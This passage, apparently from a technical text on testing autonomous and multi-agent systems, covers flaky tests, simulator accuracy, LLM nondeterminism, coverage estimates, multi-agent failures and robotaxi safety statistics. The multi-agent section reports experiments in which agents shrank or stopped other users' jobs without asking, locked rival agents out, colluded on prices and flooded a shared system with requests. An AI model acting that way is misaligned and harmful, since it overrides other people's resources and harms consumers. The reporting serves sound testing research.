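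For tests that remain flaky, the tester has to estimate a pass rate from many runs instead of relying on a single pass or fail result. Four crashes in 20 runs are compatible with a true crash rate of anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate is 20%, a single run misses the problem four times out of five, and the tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. The tester needs about 200 runs of each version of the program to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved the crash rate from 20% to 10%.

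### Was the task possible at all?

Even a repeatable failure may not be the agent's fault. If a pallet blocks every route to the storeroom, no delivery robot can succeed. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, present AIProbe, a tool that separates such cases from errors by the agent. It works in three steps:

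1. It generates varied environments and tasks by dividing the range of each setting, such as the number of obstacles, into equal intervals and sampling from all of them.
2. A separate planner searches for any sequence of actions that completes the task, trying out actions in the simulator.
3. The agent attempts the same task. If the planner succeeded and the agent fails, the agent is at fault. If no plan exists, the environment is.

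The tool works without access to the agent's internals, which is useful when the agent belongs to another company. In one of the five simulated tasks, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. Of 10,000 configurations, about 48 were impossible, and the agents failed about 98 of the possible ones. Mehta and colleagues then trained the agents with deliberate defects. When the agents could not see one another's positions, failures on possible tasks rose to about 4,700. When their training did not penalise collisions, the figure was about 3,400, and with both defects it was about 9,000. The tool clearly detects large defects of this kind. Its figures for an aircraft task are harder to interpret, because the paper gives about 54 failures in one comparison and 483 in another for what appears to be the same set-up.

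AIProbe's main weakness is its planner. In the game Flappy Bird, the planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 configurations, so the tool could not tell whether those were possible. In the task most relevant to robotics, a two-legged walker on rough ground failed in about 7,900 of 10,000 configurations. AIProbe could not determine the cause of any of these failures, because its planner needs actions to have the same effect every time and the physics engine did not guarantee that. The method therefore stops working on tasks that depend on physical bodies and contact.

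In an open system, a plan for the whole team would also not show which machine should have given way when two block each other. When robot B and the leased cleaning machine do this, a planner that controls both can easily find a way out, but that proves only that the task was possible.

### From the simulator to the building

A perfectly repeatable simulator can still be wrong. Chance and colleagues distinguish precision, which is how closely repeated runs agree, from accuracy, which is how closely their average matches the real world. A simulator in which a car always stops in 10 metres is perfectly precise, but if the real car needs 12 metres, the simulator is wrong by 2 metres every time. The difference between a simulation and the real world is called the reality gap.

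CARLA's results varied with how busy the computer was, not with conditions that make real robots vary, such as wet floors or worn wheels, so the variation did not make the simulator more realistic. Some simulators add realistic variation on purpose, such as dropped sensor readings, and Osikowicz and colleagues recommend controlling it with random seeds so that the runs are repeatable.

A control program that does better in simulation can do worse on physical robots. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) compared two automatic methods of designing control programs for swarms of 20 small wheeled robots, which had to gather in one place or forage. One method combined ready-made behaviours, and the other evolved neural networks. The neural networks did better in simulation, but the combined behaviours did better on the physical robots. A likely reason is that the neural networks,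 which are more flexible, had adapted to peculiarities of the simulator.

*SensoDat* (2024) notes that drones also behave differently in real and simulated tests. One response is to run each test in two simulators and put more trust in the results that match. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes earlier work in which two simulators together predicted the failures of a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a vehicle, better than either did alone. Matching results are less reassuring if both simulators leave out the same thing, such as wear.

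If the tester can replay a simulated failure, it is strong evidence about the program, because the program did make that decision on those inputs. A real sensor might never supply those inputs, however, and the tester may need the physical robot to find out. A simulated pass is weaker evidence because it holds only for the conditions in the simulator. Simulation also cannot provide a failure rate for everyday use unless its mix of situations matches the real one. For example, the pedestrians in the 2019 study stepped in front of the car in most tests because the researchers designed them to.

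Measurements on real machines can make a simulation more accurate. The hospital could time 50 physical approaches by each robot in the corridor, give the simulated robots the same variation in timing, and repeat the measurements as the wheels wear. It could do this for its own three robots, but not for a cleaning machine it has not yet leased.

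## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent can behave differently in two runs with the same instructions. Engineers can remove some of this variation, but the agent's behavior may still be wrong. Teams of these agents also fail in ways that testing one agent does not reveal. Newer models avoid some of these failures, mostly in teams whose agents all work for the same owner.

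### Why identical runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent that arranges deliveries in the hospital gives "robot" a probability of 60% and "porter" 40%. It will send a porter in about four runs out of ten, and that choice will shape the rest of the run because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the program always takes the most probable token.

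Other variation comes from outside the model. An agent that looks up stock levels gets a different answer when the stock changes, and a slow tool may not reply in time. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a method for testing agents, lists tool delays and model updates among the causes of variation. A provider can update a model without any action by the agent's owner. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) left Gemini 3.5 Flash out of its comparison of models because Google retired that model during preparations and sent requests for it to its successor.

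### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero usually does not make a model's output repeatable, although in theory it should. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company's engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

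A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because of rounding. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally probable.

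Thinking Machines found that the operations that produce a language model's answer give the same result every time if the batch of requests is the same. Differences between answers to the same prompt are therefore not caused by parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. Chance and colleagues suspected the same cause for variation in the CARLA simulator.

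The engineers rewrote those operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26, though the engineers had not yet done much to speed it up.

Repeatable output lets a tester replay a failure, as deterministic simulation does, but only someone who controls the server can make this change. A hospital that uses a model through another company's service cannot, and it has even less control over the models behind other firms' agents.

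### Consistent and still wrong

A deterministic agent can still be wrong. If the most probable token names the wrong drug, the agent will name the wrong drug in every run.

Kelly and colleagues measured how much of current models' unreliability comes from variation between runs. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with different details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, with its usual random sampling.

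The researchers then calculated the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be correct. A model that is right five times out of six scores only a third, because 10 of the 15 ways to pick four answers include the wrong one. For each family, they multiplied the scores of its four questions to get the chance that all 16 picked answers would be correct.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four tries at a question | Correct on all 16 tries in a family |
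|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's answers hardly vary between tries. Its chance of at least one correct answer in four tries is 97.9%, almost the same as its chance of four correct answers, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the last column comes from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it sometimes did. Making the models deterministic would not help with the questions they never answered correctly, and it would turn each question they sometimes answered correctly into one that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

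A constant error is easy to find if the tester asks the right question, but similar questions often don't reveal it. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any error had errors on only one of their four questions, so a tester who tried only the other three would have found nothing wrong.

The figures are worse than they would be for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. People also make mistakes on these questions. When four people each answered one question from every family, all four were right for 86 of the 136 families. The models had no tools and gave a single reply, so the results are for models rather than agents. If an agent made 50 such decisions, each with a 97.8% chance of being right, and its errors were independent, it would finish without an error in about a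 third of runs. A real agent might do better if it noticed some of its mistakes, or worse if later decisions relied on them.

### Estimating how many paths the tests have missed

Testers who run an agent many times also want to know how much of its possible behaviour they have seen. The all-paths criterion cannot tell them, because nobody can list the paths of an agent that chooses its next step by generating text. Bhardwaj instead estimates the number of paths from the runs. A decision path is the sequence of actions in a run, with the tool the agent used for each, for example "look up stock, reserve item, send robot". The estimated number of paths is

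d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where *d* is the number of different paths seen, *f₁* is the number seen exactly once and *f₂* is the number seen exactly twice. The formula comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have not yet found.

Suppose that 200 runs follow 40 different paths. Twenty paths appear once, ten appear twice, and the other ten account for the remaining 160 runs. The estimated total is 40 + 20² / (2 × 10) = 60 paths, so the tests have covered about two-thirds of them.

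The formula works because the number of paths seen once or twice indicates how many were missed. A path that occurs on average once in 200 runs is about as likely to appear once as not at all, and half as likely to appear twice. If all the rare paths occur at this rate, then 20 paths seen once and 10 seen twice imply that about 20 were missed.

The estimate is too low if some paths are much rarer than that. Suppose the agent also has 1,000 paths that each occur in one run in a million. There is an 82% chance that none of them appears in the 200 runs, and the estimate would then stay at 60 although the true number is over 1,000. Together these paths account for one run in a thousand, so an agent that runs 10,000 times a day would take such a path about ten times a day.

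The estimate also applies only to the test conditions. If another firm's agent joins and sends a kind of request that no test included, the tested agent may follow paths that could not have appeared in the tests. Two runs count as the same path if they use the same tools in the same order, even if one pays a supplier £10 and the other £10,000.

The estimated share of paths covered can fall as testing continues. If run 201 takes a new path, *d* rises to 41 and *f₁* to 21, so the estimated total rises to 63 and coverage drops from 67% to 65%. This is reasonable because another new path is evidence that more remain. A tester may care more about how often the agent will do something new than about how many paths exist. The Good–Turing estimate of that rate is the fraction of runs that took a path no other run took. In the original tests this was 20 of 200, so roughly one run in ten should take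 a path that the tests have not seen.

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models but reported no figures for path coverage, so it is unclear how well the estimate works for real agents. The trials were also short, averaging 112 tokens for one of the leading models.

The rest of the method deals with pass rates, and a test can return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" or "fail". If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its test runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and only just a pass after 200. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 scenarios 100 times each costs $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents on leading models. In the experiments, stopping each test as soon as the evidence was sufficient reduced the number of runs from 100 to 22, but every agent passed all its runs, which is the easiest case. Bhardwaj calculates that an agent that only just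 meets a 90% target needs about 52 runs on average.

### How teams of agents fail

*AgentAssay* presents a method for testing single agents and simple chains of agents, and Bhardwaj describes testing whole teams as an open problem. In a team, one agent's output is another's input, so a mistake can pass unchecked from agent to agent.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known classification of such failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the data are 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building agent teams, and a language model labelled the traces using 14 types of failure. The frameworks include AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI. The 14 types fall into three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the share of failures in each category but refers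 to only "200+ traces", so the figures may come from an earlier version of the data.

| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent does not keep to its task or role, or the team has no rule for when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another tells it, drifts from the task or restarts the conversation | 36.9% |
| Task verification | The team checks its result badly or not at all | 21.3% |

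These are shares of the failures, not failure rates, and they depend on how each failure was labeled. A language model can label thousands of traces, but another model may label them differently. When Kelly and colleagues had two models identify the main cause of each wrong answer in their exam, the models agreed in 84% of cases. Identifying the cause of a failure in a long conversation among several agents is probably harder.

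The teams that Cemri and colleagues studied also shared a workspace and a program that directed them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that some of the 14 types of failure in their 2025 list, such as restarting the conversation, do not arise when each agent keeps its own private record. Separate ownership adds other failures, as when an agent never finds out that another has an ability it needs. The 2025 list is therefore a useful checklist for a team with one owner, but incomplete for an open system.

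### What newer models have changed

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as predicting that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. Experiments with later models only partly support this prediction.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to write a text-based fantasy game. In the largest teams, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, respectively, but few were accepted because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate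 while also doing substantial work on shared files.

The researchers also varied how the team was organised, by assigning roles or putting one agent in charge, but this made little difference. In this experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the structure of the team. All the games were still bad, because they were hard to understand and ran at unplayable speeds. These faults would not have shown up in a count of accepted changes, and the agents had no automatic way to measure a game's quality.

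Two other experiments by Anthropic found large differences between models. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, and each agent held facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so dividing the information reduced accuracy even in the best groups.

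In the other experiment, three agents received conflicting instructions about the same program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Agents on every model began by treating the others as hostile and interfering with their work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement.

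The largest of these teams had 1,000 agents and wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic had published the first complete proof of this kind two months earlier, after 11 days of work by a researcher and dozens of agents. Early attempts at that proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, which is close to the second category in the table above. The solution was a specialised platform that recorded which statements still needed a proof.

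In the newer experiment, the agents had no such platform and no human directing them. One agent led and assigned work to the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The database handled simultaneous updates safely, which prevents the kind of error that spoiled the hospital's stock record. The team finished in 28.7 hours, generated a third as much text as in the earlier experiment, and produced a proof a seventh as long. However, Anthropic gave it a head start by supplying a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof.

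A strict grader also helped by checking each submitted proof, so an agent that made a mistake wasted time but did not damage the result. With this kind of check, a large team can tolerate a lot of inconsistency from its members. The game had no such check, and neither do most tasks that involve people's preferences.

The team was also a closed system. All the agents ran on the same model and worked for the same owner towards the same goal, each in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect. The number of agents still caused problems. When Anthropic put 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs exhausted the memory, disk space or processor time available, and someone had to stop or restart them.

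### Agents that act for different people

In an open system, agents usually act for different people or firms, called their principals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared several agents, each sent by a different person to use the same limited resource, with a single agent that received everyone's requests. The 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue of software changes before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. For the results in the table, the separate agents could message one another.

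| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (value of finished work, as share of the maximum) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue (value of accepted changes, as share of the maximum) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

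For group orders and bookings, the single agent fulfilled a given user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. The single agent is useful for comparison but seldom practical, since competing firms would not give one agent all their instructions.

The failures differed from task to task. In the computing-budget task, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A test oracle that measured only the total value of finished work would therefore have rewarded agents for stopping or shrinking other users' jobs.

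In the clinic, an urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved someone else's routine appointment. In 57% of the cases where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents missed the deadline, the agent handling the case had all the facts but did not make the booking. Opus 5 agents succeeded less often when they could message one another (69.5% of cases) than when they could not (81%). They could read shared patient notes in both versions.

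Simple remedies worked well, but each suited only some tasks. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the success rate of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Adding an agent to lead the team helped with the computing budget. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from placing an order until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running them again without the block. The comparison matters because an agent that varies between runs will sometimes succeed on a second try without any remedy.

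The clinic's instructions went to every agent. In an open system, the clinic could publish them as a condition of using its calendar, but it could not be sure that a patient's agent had followed them. A test with the clinic's own agents would show that the instructions work when every agent follows them.

Markets raise a different problem, because agents that coordinate well may harm everyone else. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market as competing sellers with the same costs, and instructed each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The harm comes from the agents' interaction, so a tester would have to look for it in prices across the whole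 market.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices, even when they have no reason to coordinate. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the program the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and come from different makers. But if many firms build their agents on the same few models, hundreds of agents may make the same mistake.

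This can bring down a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they sent automated requests up to 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Waiting for a random time before each retry, which helped the two robots that kept meeting in the corridor, would also reduce the number of requests here. But an agent that doesn't wait gets ahead of those that do, so the system's owner would have to enforce a limit on requests.

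## What records of operation can show about rare failures

Experiments can show that a failure is possible, but they seldom show how often it will happen in use. A record of operation can show how often, but the rarer the failure, the longer the record has to be. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case in an open system. The system is open because the cars share the road with people and machines that their makers do not control.

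### The 3/n rule

Robots A and B have met in the hospital corridor 300 times without colliding, and an engineer wants to know how high the collision rate could still be. If every meeting has the same chance *p* of ending in a collision, and no meeting affects another, the chance of *n* meetings in a row without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record very unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%, so the highest rate that remains plausible is the solution of

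(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 meetings without a collision, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%. Robots with a higher rate would get through 300 meetings without a collision less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower or zero. One collision in n meetings raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

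The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the chance of failure stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure.

### How many miles a self-driving car would need

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

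That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To measure a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count (1.96/√96 = 0.2). If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so measuring their rates takes far fewer miles.

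| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

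Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show before release that self-driving cars were safe. But the distance required depends heavily on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles to demonstrate. The same kind of calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 80% reduction, which a large commercial fleet can drive in a few years.

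### The 1993 limits

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software before others applied it to self-driving cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software that may fail in at most one 10-hour flight in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

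Requirements this strict are more reasonable than they look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even if a critical system fails only once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft has many critical systems, so the overall risk is higher.

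Engineers had hoped to shorten the tests by repairing each fault they found and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. Returns diminish because the common faults appear early and the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

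Engineers also hoped that redundancy would help. If three teams write the same program separately, each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, then at least two versions should fail together on about three inputs in a million. Experiments showed that the failures are not independent, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others. Redundancy still helped, but much less than it would have if the failures were independent. Measuring how often the versions fail together would again take an impractically long test.

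The limit comes from the failure rate and the speed of testing, so it does not apply to all software. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing would be enough to show that a program meets the aircraft requirement if it receives one input a month and a tester can run ten inputs a second. Flight-control software already handles at least ten inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than operating it.

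### Adding other evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini represented this knowledge with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure are therefore weak evidence that the program will run for a million more.

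In the simplest version of their model, prior knowledge has the same effect as extra failure-free operation. If it is worth *b* miles, the 3/n rule becomes

p ≈ 3/(b + n)

A company whose prior evidence was equivalent to 175 million miles would need only 100 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that its cars match human drivers on deaths. It is hard to justify a value for *b*. A good development process is one possible source of support. But if a company's last ten products all met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a chance of 11/12 that the next one will too. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high for an aircraft. They concluded that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but not claims strong enough for the most demanding systems.

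Some system designs can make the combination more powerful, and *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a calculation for them. For example, a reactor may have two shutdown programs, either of which can prevent an accident. Tests show that the main one fails at most once in 1,000 emergencies. The other is so simple that engineers are 99% sure it has no faults. An accident requires the main program to fail and the simple one to contain a fault, so the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per emergency. Multiplying the two probabilities works because a program without faults handles hard inputs as well as easy ones. It stops working if one mistaken assumption, such as a wrong idea of what a sensor measures, undermines both the test results and the confidence in the simple program.

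In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier argument and stood by it, but rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had read into it. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They wrote that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but that this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the oracle were correct.

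### The record of a robotaxi fleet

The longest published record comes from Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of fault. About a third of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate.

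| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58. Chance cannot explain differences this large, but a biased comparison could, and Waymo chose the comparison method.

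*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result using a different method. It examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 64 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Per mile, the cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

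The two studies agree on the reduction in injury crashes but not on the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of the gap, and much of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to busy districts, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. As a rough check, the rate for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is still about 47% below the lower human figure, even though that figure leaves out injuries that nobody reported to the police. The conclusion that the cars cause fewer injury crashes is therefore better supported than the exact percentage.

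About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. This cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also had far fewer crashes that set off airbags, which deploy even in an empty car. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues say the results may not hold for new cities or other companies. They could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because those companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

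### What fleets have reached since 2016

Waymo's fleet has driven farther than every distance in Kalra and Paddock's table for injuries and crashes. Its roughly 183 injury crashes are enough to measure its injury-crash rate to within about 15%. But Waymo gathered this evidence in commercial service, and Kalra and Paddock had asked what companies could show before release.

The evidence on deaths is less clear. At Waymo's pace of over 4 million miles a week, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that distance is enough only if there were no deaths. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. At the current pace, Waymo would need about 40 more years to reach 8.8 billion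 miles.

The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national figure that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. Against this benchmark, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

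### When the miles are not alike

The 3/n rule treats every mile as a repetition of the same trial, but Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, and passengers ride only with the current one. The company pools the miles because smaller groups would give weaker statistics. The pool leans towards recent versions, since the fleet drove more than four-fifths of the miles after 2024.

If a company drove 4 million miles a week and replaced its software every six weeks, each version would drive 24 million miles. Human drivers would have about 90 injury crashes in that distance, by Waymo's benchmark, so the company would soon notice a version that was no safer than human drivers. But if a version drove all 24 million miles without a death, the company could conclude only that its death rate was below 12.5 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 11 times the national human rate.

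The company could count earlier versions' miles as prior evidence if it could show that the update changed little. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. To approve a release, Waymo relies on a safety case rather than the crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by tests and analysis, that the system is safe enough.

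The operational profile, the mix of situations that the cars meet, changes too. Waymo's record includes little or no driving on snow, and even a record with some snow could be misleading. If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.03 failures per million miles. But if only 0.1% of those miles were on snow, the limit for snow alone is 3/100,000, or 30 failures per million miles. In a city where a tenth of driving is on snow, the overall rate could then be 3 per million miles, which is 100 times the limit calculated from the whole record.

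In an open system, the profile can change even if the fleet stays on the same streets, because other participants arrive. If cars meet at random, about one encounter in 10,000 is between two robotaxis when 1% of cars are robotaxis, and about one in 100 when 10% are. Teoh and colleagues mention two such encounters in 2023 that ended in minor sideswipes, both between cars belonging to the robotaxi company Cruise. A record from the early years would contain few encounters between robotaxis, and fewer still between robotaxis from different companies.

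### Failures that strike many vehicles at once

Some events affect a whole fleet at once, as a power cut in San Francisco did in December 2025. A fleet of 4,000 robotaxis in one city, each driving 1,000 miles a week, would cover 100 million miles in 25 weeks. If the city has a major emergency, such as a blackout or a flood, about twice a year, the fleet would experience about one over those miles. All the cars would face dead traffic lights and blocked roads on the same day, with the same software. If that software cannot handle these conditions, thousands of cars may stop together, so the emergency is closer to one trial of the software than to 4,000.

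After one success, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule excludes only failure rates above 95%. To show that the fleet fails in less than 10% of emergencies, the company would need 29 emergencies without a failure, which would take more than 14 years. Doubling the number of cars would not help. The fleet would reach 100 million miles in half the time, so it would encounter half as many emergencies on average over those miles, and each emergency could strand twice as many cars.

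An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures happen independently or together. Two fleets could each strand one car per million miles on average, even if cars in the first fail independently and 1,000 cars in the second fail together once every billion miles. After 100 million miles, the first fleet will almost certainly have stranded about 100 cars, while the second has about a 90% chance of having stranded none.

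A record of crashes may also omit the failure. Waymo counts a crash when another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but a street full of stopped robotaxis could delay an ambulance without causing a crash.

Operating in more cities provides more trials, since a blackout in Phoenix is a separate event from one in Atlanta. It doesn't add trials of a faulty update or a broken central server that affects every city at once. Simulated emergencies can also add trials, within the limits of the simulator. For these failures, the operator should report how many emergencies and updates its fleet has been through, because mileage provides almost no information about them.

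## Investigations of failures in deployed systems

An investigation of a single failure can show how it happened and which test would have revealed it, even where mileage is of little help. Three well-documented cases are the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, an Amazon outage in October 2025, and the stalling of Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025. In all three, most of the programs involved worked as designed.

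### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below its opening level, losing 600 of those points in five minutes. A stock market is an open system because each firm runs its own trading programs, keeps them secret and can withdraw them at any moment.

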